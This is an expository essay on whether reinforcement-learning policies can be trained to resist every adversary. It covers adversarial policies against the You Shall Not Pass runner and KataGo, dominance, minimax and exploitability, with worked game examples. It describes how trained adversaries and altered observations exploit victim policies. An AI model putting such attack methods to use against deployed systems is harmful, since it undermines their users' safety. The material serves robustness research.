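# Dominant strategies and robust victim policies: can a policy be trained to resist every adversary?

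## Policies, victims and adversaries

In game theory, a dominant strategy does at least as well as every other strategy, whatever the opponent does. A player who has one can choose it without predicting what the opponent will do. Few interesting games have a dominant strategy, so game theorists also use weaker notions. The best known is a strategy that guarantees at least a certain result against every opponent.

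Machine learning researchers train programs to play games and control robots, and want them to perform well against any opponent, including one trying to make them fail. A *policy* is a rule that gives a player's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation the player can observe. The *victim* is the player whose policy is under attack, and an *adversary* is an opponent chosen or trained to make the victim do badly. Playing well against ordinary opponents gives a program little protection against adversaries. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained adversaries won more than 97% of their games against the Go program KataGo at a superhuman setting. Can training produce a policy that resists every adversary, and what should "resists" mean?

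### A runner and a blocker

Much of the early work on this question uses a simulated game called You Shall Not Pass. Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI built it in 2017 as one of a set of two-player contests in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Two humanoid robots, a runner and a blocker, start facing each other. The runner wins if it reaches a finish line behind the blocker; otherwise the blocker wins. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, used the trained runner as their victim, and their description of the game supplies most of the vocabulary.

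The *state* of the game at each moment is the position and velocity of every limb of both robots. Each robot observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, but only the positions of its opponent's joints. It then takes an *action* by applying forces at its joints. The simulator computes the next state from the current state and both actions, and gives each robot a numerical *reward*.

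Formally, this arrangement is a Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each player, and a transition function T, where T(s, a, b) gives the probability of each possible next state when the players take actions a and b in state s. Each player tries to maximise the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is its reward at step t and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count slightly less. Gleave and colleagues set γ to 0.99 when they trained their adversaries. They gave a reward only at the end of the game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie, so the sum reflects little more than who won.

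The runner's policy is a small neural network with no memory, so its action depends only on the current observation. (The soccer and sumo contests in the same set use networks with memory, so their policies can respond to what happened earlier in the game.) The runner's network is a complete rule in the sense of the definition. It will produce an action when it receives the joint positions of a blocker lying on its back with its legs in the air, whether or not any blocker did that in training, but the definition doesn't require the action to be sensible.

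Bansal's team trained the runner by *reinforcement learning*, a form of large-scale trial and error in which the program plays and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. They used *self-play*, which means training a policy against current or past copies of itself or, in a game with two different roles, against a partner that learns alongside it. The runner played against randomly chosen old versions of its blocker. Each policy in the set trained for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps.

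This runner was not robust, even though it had faced opponents that were trying to beat it throughout its training. A blocker that Gleave and colleagues trained purely to beat it won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. In an interview with Filan (2020), Gleave guessed that self-play probably explores only a small part of the space of possible policies, which leaves many opponents the runner has never faced.

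### Payoffs, best responses and mixed policies

J(π, ν) is the victim's expected payoff when it plays policy π and the opponent plays policy ν. It is an expectation because the policies and the starting positions can involve chance. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, J is the victim's win rate.

You Shall Not Pass is a *zero-sum game*, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. (With wins at 1 and losses at 0, the two payoffs add up to 1, but subtracting a half from each makes the sum zero without changing the players' incentives.) In a zero-sum game, the worst opponent for the victim is the one that plays best for itself against that victim, so an attacker needs no motive beyond winning. Gleave and colleagues avoid collaborative tasks such as driving because even the optimal policy may be exploitable there, so a successful attack would not show that anything was wrong with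 the victim.

Now suppose, to have something small enough to calculate with, that each robot has only two policies. The runner can sprint straight ahead or swerve. The blocker can charge or wait at the line. These invented numbers are the runner's win rates:

| | Blocker charges | Blocker waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Runner sprints** | 30% | 80% |
| **Runner swerves** | 70% | 40% |

A *best response* is a policy with the highest expected payoff against a given opponent. The runner's best response is to swerve if the blocker charges and to sprint if the blocker waits. The blocker wants to keep the runner's payoff low, so its best response is to charge if the runner sprints and to wait if the runner swerves. Whichever policy the runner chooses, the blocker has a reply that lowers the runner's payoff.

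The runner can raise its worst-case win rate by using a *mixed policy*, which is a policy chosen at random from several, with fixed probabilities, before play begins. If the runner tosses a coin between sprinting and swerving, its win rate against a charging blocker is ½ × 30 + ½ × 70 = 50%, and against a waiting blocker it is ½ × 80 + ½ × 40 = 60%. Even if the blocker knows about the coin, it can't push the runner below 50%, because it has to choose without seeing how the coin lands. A mixed policy differs slightly from a policy that randomises during play, as a single network may do when it gives probabilities for its next action. The mixed player draws a policy once and follows it to the end of the game.

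In the real game, nobody can write out the table, because each player has a vast number of possible policies and only a tiny fraction have been tried. Researchers can still approximate best responses by holding one player's policy fixed. That player then becomes part of the other's environment, which leaves an ordinary one-player problem where reinforcement learning can look for a good policy. Reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, so the worst adversary that researchers have found for a policy may be considerably milder than the worst one that exists.

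### Which adversaries

In most of this work the adversary is another player, acting within the rules. In the contest between a runner and a blocker, it controls the blocker and can change what the runner, its victim, observes only by moving. It is also limited by the simulated physics, in which two limbs can't occupy the same space. Some of the other contests add further limits: a goalie loses if it strays too far from the goal, and a sumo wrestler loses if it falls over. Gleave and colleagues let the adversary play against the victim any number of times and observe its actions, but don't give it access to the weights of the victim's network.

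The victim does not learn during the attack. This reflects practice in safety-critical systems, where developers normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining can't introduce new faults. But a frozen victim is hard to defend. Gleave told Filan that if someone could keep wiping his memory and replaying him at chess, they would probably find some move that reliably made him do something incredibly stupid.

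In other studies, the attacker alters each observation before the victim's policy receives it, typically by a small amount, such as faint noise on the pixels of an image. Gleave objects that anyone who can write to a robot's sensors has much easier ways of breaking the robot. Pedestrians and other drivers can change what a self-driving car's camera picks up, but they cannot make a building disappear. The objection seems right as a point about security, but altered observations can also represent sensor errors, where the worst case matters even without an attacker.

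The notation covers both kinds of attack. When the attacker alters the victim's observations, ν is the rule for altering them, and J(π, ν) is still the victim's expected return. The two kinds differ in which ν the researchers allow. "Every adversary" always means every adversary in some set, and a policy that resists small changes to its observations may have no defence against a blocker that lies down.

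### The question

The most ambitious form of the question comes from Sergei Volodin's internship project in the summer of 2020 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley research group with which Gleave also worked. According to Volodin's EPFL Alumni profile, the internship ran from June to September and the results are in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post is labelled "draft". Gleave, Dennis and colleagues credit the work to Volodin and others, and date it to 2020, in *Adversarial Policies*, the slides for a talk with the same title as their paper. That date fits the project's code, HumanCompatibleAI's *Better defenses against Adversarial Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which last changed on 8 December of that year.

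Volodin's perfect solution would be a black box, meaning a procedure whose inner workings don't matter, that outputs a policy dominant over all others. In symbols, the box should return a policy π\* such that

J(π\*, ν) ≥ J(π, ν) for every policy π and every opponent ν.

Failing that, Volodin would settle for a box that takes a given policy and improves on it. Feed in π, and out comes a π′ that is dominant with respect to π:

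J(π′, ν) ≥ J(π, ν) for every opponent ν, with a strict improvement against at least one.

The strict improvement has to be there, or the box could hand back the policy it was given and claim success.

The second request is more demanding than it looks. Game theorists call a policy *dominated* if some other policy, possibly mixed, is never worse and is better against at least one opponent. The box is supposed to produce such a policy, π′, so it can succeed only when the policy it receives is dominated. In the table of invented win rates, sprinting and swerving are both easy to exploit, but the box would have nothing to return for either. Sprinting is the only way to get 80% against a waiting blocker, so any replacement, mixed or not, would do worse against that blocker. Swerving is likewise the only best response to a charging blocker.

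### Three aims that are easy to confuse

A "robust" policy can mean any of three things, and a result about one may have very little bearing on the others.

A policy is *dominant* if it is the best available policy against every opponent. None of the runner's policies in the table is dominant, and the coin toss falls 20 points short of the best response in both columns.

A policy π *never falls below a floor* c if J(π, ν) ≥ c for every opponent ν. This condition does not compare π with other policies. Sprinting has a floor of 30%, swerving 40% and the coin toss 50%. The coin toss is therefore the safest of the three, but it is not the best reply to either of the blocker's two policies.

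A policy *beats the adversaries found so far* if it gets a good payoff against those on a finite list ν₁, …, νₙ. If the only known blocker is the one that waits, sprinting passes this test with 80%, and would keep passing until someone thought of a blocker that charges.

A dominant policy, if one exists, also has the highest possible floor. If π does at least as well as π′ against every opponent, its worst result can't be lower than the worst result of π′. That floor may still be low, since in a game stacked against the runner, the dominant policy might lose nearly every time. A policy's floor applies to every adversary on any list, including lists nobody has drawn up yet. But a policy with the highest floor need not be dominant, and a policy that achieves some minimum result against every adversary on one list may do worse against others.

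One successful attack sets an upper limit on a policy's floor, its lowest win rate against any adversary. If an adversary wins 86% of its games against the runner, the runner's floor is at most 14%, however well it does against everyone else. A failed attack doesn't prove that a policy is robust, because a longer or better search might have succeeded. Average results are even weaker evidence. Gleave's team reports in AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) that its victims did well on average against a range of normal and random opponents but extremely badly in the worst case, which a person would have struggled to find by hand. The team recommends routinely testing safety-critical policies by attacking them.

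All three aims appear in Volodin's post. The two black boxes are about dominance. Volodin also wants a victim that no adversary can exploit, which amounts to asking for a floor. For the experiments, which mostly found new adversaries, Volodin adopted a more practical standard: the defended runner should do about as well as before against the normal blocker, beat every adversary found earlier, and not lose much to a new one found within a reasonable amount of training. A runner could fully meet that standard and still be far from dominant.

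## When one policy is best against every opponent

Volodin's perfect black box would output a policy that does at least as well as any other against every opponent. Game theorists distinguish three versions of this condition, which differ in how often the inequality has to be strict. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, define them for two policies at a time:

- π *strictly dominates* π′ if J(π, ν) > J(π′, ν) for every opponent ν.
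- π *weakly dominates* π′ if J(π, ν) ≥ J(π′, ν) for every ν, with a strict inequality for at least one.
- π *very weakly dominates* π′ if J(π, ν) ≥ J(π′, ν) for every ν, and that is all.

A policy is strictly, weakly or very weakly *dominant* if it stands in that relation to every other policy.

Doing "at least as well against every opponent" is very weak dominance. It allows ties everywhere, so two policies that always earn the same payoffs dominate each other, and Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that game theorists generally consider it the least important of the three kinds for that reason. It is still the sensible standard for a trained policy. Two neural networks may differ only in situations that never come up, and it would be odd to say that neither is dominant because the other is just as good. Strict dominance is unattainable in almost any game that lasts more than a few moves. If a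 policy is changed only in a position that some opponent never allows, the old and new versions tie against that opponent. From here on, "dominant" without an adverb means very weakly dominant.

Suppose the runner in the invented table of win rates learns a third policy, a feint:

| | Blocker charges | Blocker waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Runner sprints** | 30% | 80% |
| **Runner swerves** | 70% | 40% |
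| **Runner feints** | 70% | 80% |

The feint is weakly dominant because it never does worse than sprinting or swerving, and it does better than each of them in one column. With win rates of 75% and 85%, it would be strictly dominant. If the runner could also feint to the other side with the same two win rates as the first feint, both feints would be only very weakly dominant.

### A test for dominance

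A policy π\* is a best response to an opponent ν if J(π\*, ν) ≥ J(π, ν) for every policy π. Dominance requires this inequality for every ν as well, so π\* is dominant exactly when it is a best response to every opponent. If BR(ν) is the set of best responses to ν, the dominant policies are those that belong to every BR(ν). A dominant policy therefore exists exactly when these sets have a member in common.

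No dominant policy exists if two opponents have no best response in common. The charging blocker and the waiting blocker are two such opponents if the runner can only sprint or swerve.

If a game with finitely many policies has no dominant policy, there are always two opponents with no best response in common, though one of them may be mixed. Suppose three opponents have the best responses {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. Every two of these sets overlap, but no policy is in all three. Now consider a mixed opponent that tosses a coin to decide whether to play as the first or the second. Only b is a best response to both, so b is the only best response to the mixed opponent, and it is not a best response to the third. In any game with finitely many policies, we can find such a pair by adding opponents to the mixture until the next one would leave no best response common to them all. The mixture and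 that next opponent are the pair.

Going the other way, to prove that a policy is dominant, nobody needs to check the mixed opponents. Etessami, in *Computing solutions for General Strategic Games*, calls the proof an easy "weighted average" argument. If an opponent plays ν₁ with probability p and ν₂ otherwise, the victim's expected payoff is

p · J(π, ν₁) + (1 − p) · J(π, ν₂).

If π\* does at least as well as π in each of the two terms, it does at least as well in the sum. The argument also covers an opponent that randomises during play, because that opponent could make all its random choices before the game starts. This requires the set of deterministic opponents to include ones that can remember the game so far.

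The victim doesn't need mixed policies either. Suppose a mixed policy is dominant. Its payoff against any ν is a weighted average of the payoffs of the policies it mixes, and none of these can exceed the average, because the mixture is dominant. So they all equal it, and each of them is dominant by itself. Etessami's algorithm therefore checks only unmixed policies, comparing each with every other against every unmixed opponent. If none always does at least as well as the others, no dominant policy exists. This works well for payoff tables that fit on a page, but even tic-tac-toe has far too many policies, so for real games one has to reason from the rules instead.

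### Games that have a dominant policy

The easiest case is a contest in which neither player affects the other's performance. For example, two students sit the same exam, and each one's payoff is their own score minus the other's. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game *transitive* if its payoffs have the form J(π, ν) = f(π) − f(ν), where f is a rating. The opponent's rating shifts the payoffs of all the victim's policies by the same amount, so the policy with the highest f is a best response to every opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that one could find it by training against any single fixed opponent.

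The highest-rated policy is still dominant if the payoff is the probability of winning under the Elo system, rather than the difference in ratings itself. In that system, which chess and Go players use for ratings, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−αx)), where x is the difference in ratings and α is a positive constant, so it rises with x. But the dominant policy is harder to find. With α = 1, a policy rated 5 points above its opponent wins 99.3% of games and one rated 6 points above wins 99.8%, so training against a much weaker opponent gives hardly any signal that the policy is improving.

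In *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016) consider two-player games that need not be zero-sum. They prove that if what a player gains by switching from one action to another never depends on the other player's action, the player has a strictly dominant strategy, unless two actions tie for best.

Auctions are more interesting, because there the players do affect each other. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, proposed that bidders submit sealed bids, and that the highest bidder win but pay only the second-highest bid. Take a bidder to whom a painting is worth $100. These are the bidder's gains from three possible bids, depending on the highest bid among the rivals:

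| | Rival bids $80 | Rival bids $90 | Rival bids $110 | Rival bids $130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bid $85** | $20 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| **Bid $100** | $20 | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| **Bid $120** | $20 | $10 | −$10 | $0 |

Bidding $85 loses the painting to the rival at $90 and misses a $10 profit. Bidding $120 beats the rival at $110 but results in a $10 loss. The bidder's own bid determines whether it wins, but not what it pays. It profits from winning only when the highest rival bid is below $100, and a bid of $100 wins in all those cases and loses whenever a rival bids more than $100. If the rival also bids $100, the auctioneer breaks the tie at random, as in the version that Brown University's *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025) describes, and the bidder gains nothing either way. Bidding one's value is therefore weakly dominant. It ties with other bids in most columns, but for any other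 bid there is some rival against which it does better.

Whether a dominant bid exists depends on the payment rule. If the winner pays its own bid, the best reply to a rival at $80 is slightly more than $80, and the best reply to a rival at $60 is slightly more than $60. No single bid is best against both, so there is no dominant bid. Vickrey works out the equilibrium when each of N bidders draws a value uniformly from the same range starting at zero. Each bids (N − 1)/N of its value, which is half against one rival and 90% against nine. A bidder who doesn't know the number of rivals, or what they are likely to think the item is worth, can't work out what to bid. Charging the winner the third-highest bid doesn't produce a dominant bid either, because bidders should then bid somewhat above their value, by an amount that again depends on the others.

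Even under the second-price rule, whether a strategy is dominant depends on what the opponents can do. Vickrey assumes that the bidders don't collude, and he worries about a seller who uses a "shill" to put in a late bid just below the top one. Suppose the item is worth $100 to a bidder. Against a shill who always sees the top bid first, bidding $100 earns almost nothing and bidding $85 earns about $15. But against an honest rival who bids $90, bidding $85 loses an item that a $100 bid would have won for $90. No bid is best against both opponents, so the bidder no longer has a dominant strategy once the shill is possible. To prevent this, Vickrey suggests having a trustworthy third party collect and certify the bids.

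In games where one can only win or lose, a policy that always wins is dominant, because no policy can do better than win. If nothing is hidden, chance plays no part, and the game must end without a draw, one of the players always has such a policy. (Work backwards from the final positions: a position is won for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the other player, and lost otherwise. Continuing back to the start labels the whole game.)

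The classic example is Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, usually 11 by 11, and each tries to connect its own pair of opposite sides. A draw is impossible, because the only way to block one connection is to complete the other. Around 1949 John Nash proved that the first player can force a win. Since there are no draws, one player must have a winning strategy. Suppose it were the second player. The first player could then place a stone anywhere and follow the second player's strategy, ignoring the extra stone. If the strategy called for the cell that stone occupies, they would place another stone anywhere. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so both players would win, which is impossible.

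The first player therefore has a dominant policy on a board of any size, but the proof doesn't provide one. Finding one has taken a lot of work even on small boards. Researchers published an explicit winning strategy for the 7×7 board in 2002, and by 2013 computers had solved every opening on boards up to 9×9. Most people play with a swap rule, which lets the second player take over the first player's position after one move. The second player then has the dominant policy, swapping only when the opening stone is a winning one.

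A player that moves last and sees everything relevant can also have a dominant policy, even if it can't force a win. If the runner again has no feint but sees whether the blocker is charging or waiting before it commits, it has four policies: always sprint, always swerve, swerve only at a charging blocker, and swerve only at a waiting one. Swerving only at a charging blocker wins 70% and 80% of the time, the best available in each column, so it is dominant. In general, a defender in this position can choose the best reply to whatever the opponent has done, and it has nothing to trade off because the opponent has no move left.

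Both conditions are needed. If the blocker can start with the same crouch whether it is about to charge or wait, the runner can't tell which is coming and must again choose between 30/80 and 70/40. A language model is in the same position when a harmless user and a malicious one send it the same words.

### Games without one

Rock-paper-scissors has no policy that is best against every opponent. With payoffs of 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, the only best response to rock is paper, and the only best response to scissors is rock. Choosing each move with probability ⅓ guarantees an average payoff of 0 against any opponent. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a policy with the best possible guarantee, but here that policy averages 0 against an opponent who always plays rock, while paper gets 1.

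Tic-tac-toe is a better guide to real games. Nothing is hidden, and players who make no mistakes always draw. A perfect player's policy never loses, but it isn't dominant.

The victim plays X and moves first, scoring 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Opponent A plays perfectly except that it replies in the top-middle square when X opens in the top-left corner. This mistake loses the game, because X can take the centre and threaten the diagonal. A has to block in the bottom-right corner, and X then takes the bottom-left corner, threatening two lines at once. Opponent B's only mistake is to reply in the top-middle square when X opens in the centre. X then takes the top-left corner, which leads to the same position as against A.

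The best response to A opens in the top-left corner, and the best response to B opens in the centre. Each wins every time against its opponent, while any other opening only draws. No policy is a best response to both, because X can make only one opening move per game. Opening in the corner with probability p scores at most p against A and 1 − p against B. X can always avoid losing, but it can't take advantage of every mistake an opponent might make.

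The same construction works in almost any game where the opponent can see how the victim starts. In You Shall Not Pass, the set of all opponents includes a blocker that lies down if the runner leads with its left foot and otherwise defends as well as it can. A second blocker does the same for the right foot. If some way of blocking stops even the best runner some of the time, the runner has to lead with its left foot to do its best against the first blocker and with its right foot against the second. The runner therefore has no dominant policy, whatever network it uses and however long it trains.

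The construction fails only when the victim can already guarantee the highest possible payoff, as with a forced win, because it then can't gain more from any opponent. In Hex, the second player has no forced win. It loses to a perfect first player whatever it does, so all its policies tie against that opponent. But one imperfect first player might lose only if the second player replies in the centre, and another only if the reply is near an edge. No policy is a best response to both, so the second player has no dominant policy.

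### Go with half-point scoring

In Go, one of the two colours has a dominant policy. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) uses rules under which each player scores its stones on the board plus the empty regions that only its stones border. White also gets a bonus, the *komi*, to make up for moving second. If the komi is a whole number plus a half, the game can't end in a draw. The *positional superko* rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. The number of positions is finite and two passes in a row end the game, so every game must end.

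One colour can therefore force a win, and any policy that does so is dominant. Which colour can do so depends on the komi. Let v be the number of points by which Black wins before komi if both sides play perfectly. Black can force a win if the komi is below v, and White can if it is above v. Kharma and Schintke find v by proving that Black wins at a komi of v − ½ and that White wins at v + ½. A proof for Black is a tree that gives one move for each of Black's turns and covers every legal reply by White, so it specifies a dominant policy, at least up to positions where simpler reasoning shows that Black has won. Such a policy has to take the history of the game into account because superko can make a capture legal after one sequence of moves and illegal after another, so the same board may be won in one game and lost in another.

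On a board of 5 by 6 points, v is 4. Black has a dominant policy at a komi of 3.5, and White has one at 4.5. Their solver needed 316 billion search steps for the first proof and 1,235 billion for the second, which took 3.9 and 14.8 hours on a machine with 192 threads. On boards with at least two rows, the work grows about tenfold for every two or three extra points. They estimate that 6×6 would take at least 10¹⁴ steps, or about 50 days on one of their machines. If the work kept growing at even the slower of these rates, a full board of 361 points would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ times as many steps as 6×6. A dominant policy for the full board exists, but nobody knows which colour it belongs to at the usual komi, and nobody can compute it by any known method.

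So the adversaries' wins showed that KataGo lacked a dominant policy, but not that one was impossible. However, no dominant policy exists for a program that has to play both colours, because one of the colours always lacks a forced win.

All this assumes that a win by half a point is as good as a win by fifty. If the payoff is the margin, the tic-tac-toe argument applies again, since different opponents may give away points after different moves. On the 5×5 board v is 25, so Black can take every point. No policy can get more than that, so a policy that guarantees it is dominant even when the payoff is the margin. On the 5×6 board, a policy that only guarantees a margin of 4 would not be dominant.

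A small rule change can switch which colour has a dominant policy. On the 4×7 board, earlier researchers found that Black can take all 28 points under rules that handle repeated positions differently. Under superko, Kharma and Schintke get a value of only 12. They replayed the published best line and found that White can refute it after Black's 25th move. White captures a stone, and Black could win by recapturing immediately, but superko forbids this because it would recreate an earlier position. Any other move that changes the board leaves Black's group open to capture, so Black has to pass. White passes too, and the game ends with White's group alive. Under the earlier rules, a pass lifts the ban, so the game continues and Black recaptures and wins everything. With a komi of 20.5, Black has a dominant policy under the earlier rules and White has one under superko.

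### Transitive and cyclic parts

Exam scores and rock-paper-scissors are opposite extremes, and Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of one game of each kind. A game is *symmetric* if both players choose from the same policies and swapping their policies flips the sign of the payoff, so J(π, ν) = −J(ν, π). In the transitive part of the sum, the payoff is the difference between the two policies' ratings. In the *cyclic* part, each policy's payoffs average to zero over all opponents.

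The split is easy to calculate. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) sets each policy's rating to its average payoff against the whole population, defines the cyclic part as whatever remains after subtracting the difference in ratings, and proves that no other split meets the conditions. Suppose there are three policies, with these invented win rates for the policy in each row:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
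|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50% | 75% | 55% |
| **B** | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| **C** | 45% | 25% | 50% |

Subtract 50 from each number to make the game zero-sum. A's rating is then (0 + 25 + 5)/3 = 10, B's is 0 and C's is −10. The payoffs split as follows:

| | Payoff | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A against B** | +25 | +10 | +15 |
| **B against C** | +25 | +10 | +15 |
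| **A against C** | +5 | +20 | −15 |

The last column is rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 15, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In the full game, A beats both of the others and has the highest rating. That doesn't make A dominant, because a dominant policy must be the best choice against every opponent. Against C, B is a better choice than A, winning 75% of the time compared with A's 55%.

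If the ratings stay the same, whether A is dominant depends on the stakes of the cyclic part. When the stakes are 5 or less, A is dominant because its lead in rating makes up for its bad match-up with C. Between 5 and 20, A still beats every opponent, but it isn't dominant because B does better against C. Above 20, C beats A, and the wins form a cycle. A game with a cyclic part can therefore still have a dominant policy, as long as the cyclic part is small enough compared with the gaps in rating.

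A purely cyclic game has a dominant policy only if every match is a tie. A dominant policy does at least as well against each opponent as that opponent does against itself, so its payoffs are all at least 0. Since they average to 0, they must all be exactly 0. No other policy can then get more than 0 against any opponent, and since one player's loss is the other's gain, none can get less either.

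A game can have a component with a dominant strategy and still have no dominant policy as a whole. Hwang and Rey-Bellet give a 3×3 example for games that needn't be zero-sum. They add together a game in which the first strategy is dominant, rock-paper-scissors, a game in which the players share the same interests, and a game in which no player's choice affects its own payoff. In the combined game, the row player has a different best response to each of the column player's three strategies.

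Ratings also depend on who is in the population. If a second copy of C joins, A's rating falls from 10 to 8.75 and B's rises from 0 to 6.25, although no policy plays differently. Copies don't affect dominance, because it doesn't average over opponents. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that Elo can't represent a cycle, because it sums up each player's strength in a single number. A leaderboard may rank the right policy first and still be wrong about which policy to use against a given opponent.

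Balduzzi and colleagues say that few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) shows that the cycles in real games can be enormous, because policies can use their early moves as a code. Two players first signal which policies they are, while either can still win, and then act out the result that a prearranged table gives for that pairing. Tic-tac-toe has room to signal about 5.58 bits, enough for 47 policies with any pattern of wins and losses among them. Go has room for at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. Even so, the colour with the forced win in Go has a policy that beats every one of them.

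These policies are weak because they spend their moves on signalling. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that real games are shaped like a spinning top, with many cycles among mediocre policies and fewer as play gets stronger. They found this shape in samples of policies from nine games. If they are right, a single rating describes matches among top players quite well. A strong victim policy can still be vulnerable, though, because an adversary doesn't have to be a top player. It may lose to most opponents and still beat the victim by exploiting one weakness.

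### What training can change

A researcher who trains twenty policies and tabulates their win rates may well find that one policy dominates the others. This is little evidence that it is dominant in the full game, which includes policies the researcher hasn't trained. Someone who had seen only rock and paper, and not scissors, would conclude that paper is dominant. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a policy that looks dominated may belong to a cycle we have only partly seen.

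The rules specify who moves when, what each player can observe, which opponents are allowed and what counts as a good result. Together these determine the full table, and training only selects a row from it. A larger network may make more rows available, and better training may find a better one among them, but if two permitted opponents have no best response in common, the row that Volodin's first black box is supposed to return doesn't exist. Changing the rules can create such a row, as Vickrey did for auctions. Shoham and Leyton-Brown remark that dominant strategies are rare in naturally occurring games and matter most in games that experts have designed. Someone who builds a system can sometimes redesign the game, for example by letting the defender see more before it acts or by limiting what an opponent can do, but a player who can't change the rules will usually have to settle for a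 guarantee.

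## What a policy can guarantee against every opponent

A player without a dominant policy can still look for the policy with the highest floor. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved the *minimax theorem*, which describes the best floor available. It covers two-player zero-sum games in which each player has finitely many policies and can mix them. Every such game has a number v, the *value of the game*, for which

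max over π of [min over ν of J(π, ν)] = min over ν of [max over π of J(π, ν)] = v.

On the left, the victim chooses its policy first and the opponent replies with whatever hurts it most; on the right, the order is reversed. Replying is never worse than going first, so the left side can't exceed the right in any game. Von Neumann proved that the two sides are equal when both players can randomize. The victim could therefore announce its policy in advance and lose nothing, as long as it kept the result of the random draw secret. A policy that guarantees v is a *minimax policy*.

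### A penalty kick

Suppose a footballer takes a penalty with these chances of scoring, where left and right are the kicker's for both players:

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| **Kicker shoots left** | 60% | 90% |
| **Kicker shoots right** | 90% | 70% |

A kicker who always shoots left scores at least 60% of the time, and one who always shoots right scores at least 70%. A keeper who always dives the same way can concede 90% of the time. Without mixing, the kicker can guarantee a scoring rate of only 70%, and the keeper can't guarantee keeping it below 90%.

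Now let the kicker shoot left with probability p. The chance of scoring is

- 0.6p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.3p if the keeper dives left
- 0.9p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.2p if the keeper dives right.

The first falls and the second rises as p increases, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at p = 0.4. Shooting left 40% of the time guarantees the kicker 78% whatever the keeper does. A keeper who dives left 40% of the time also holds every kicker to 78%, so 78% is the value of the game.

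The invented numbers are close to real ones. *Data*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives scoring rates of 58%, 95%, 93% and 70% in the same four cells, based on 1,417 professional kicks collected by the economist Ignacio Palacios-Huerta. With those rates the kicker should shoot left 38% of the time, and the value of the game is about 80%. According to the LSE, the players in two studies by Palacios-Huerta aimed about 40% of their shots left. In *Professionals play minimax* (2003), Palacios-Huerta also found that players did equally well with either choice, as the theory predicts, and that their choices did not depend on their earlier ones. This independence matters because a kicker who alternated sides would get the proportions roughly right but still be easy to predict.

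Randomising helps only when the opponent has to act without knowing something. In tic-tac-toe or Go, where players take turns and see everything, working backwards from the final positions gives a minimax policy that never randomises. In poker, if a player always bets with good cards and never with bad ones, an opponent can learn to tell which it holds. A poker player that remembers everything it has seen and done can randomise at each decision and get the same expected payoffs as if it had chosen a whole policy at random before the game.

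The theorem can fail when players have infinitely many policies. The robots in You Shall Not Pass can apply any force within a range, but the computer stores each force to a limited number of digits. With a time limit on the match, the simulated game is therefore finite and has a value, though nobody knows what it is.

### Which side can avoid losing

In a symmetric zero-sum game, the value is 0. If one player could guarantee an average payoff above 0, the other could do so with the same policy, which is impossible because the payoffs add up to 0. Some policy therefore never loses on average to any opponent.

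Many games give one side an advantage, but they become symmetric if the players take each side half the time. Some policy for Go would therefore win at least half its games against any opponent if it alternated colours. A program that alternates colours and loses 97% of its games must lose at least 94% of the games it plays with the colour that has a forced win, all of which it could have won with perfect play.

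A victim that always plays the same side has no such assurance. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, calculated the values of five games, including Dark Hex on a 3×3 board, in which neither player sees the other's stones. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the game's value to the first player is 1.00, so the second player loses every game against correct play, however well it is trained. Under the standard rules, a player who tries an occupied cell chooses again. In an "abrupt" version, the player loses the turn instead, and the value drops to 0.38, so a perfect second player can win about 31% of its games.

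A losing victim is therefore not proof of bad training. The runner in You Shall Not Pass won at most 14% of its games against the trained blocker, but that would be a good result if the value of the game to the runner were 14%. Finding another runner that beats this blocker wouldn't prove bad training either, because even a minimax policy can do worse than another policy against a particular opponent. The minimax kicker, for example, scores 78% against a keeper who always dives left, while shooting right would score 90%. To show that the runner's floor is too low, one would need a runner whose floor across all blockers is higher.

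### Exploitability

The *exploitability* of a policy is the distance between its floor and the value:

exploitability(π) = v − min over ν of J(π, ν).

Always shooting left has an exploitability of 18 percentage points, always shooting right has 8, tossing a coin has 3, and the minimax policy has 0.

This formula requires the value, which is usually as hard to find as a minimax policy. Fortunately, the value cancels out when researchers test a policy for each side together. Let π₁ be the first player's policy and π₂ the second's, with J always the first player's payoff. The first policy falls short of the value by v − min over ν of J(π₁, ν), and the second concedes max over π of J(π, π₂) − v too much. The average of the two is

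½ × [max over π of J(π, π₂) − min over ν of J(π₁, ν)].

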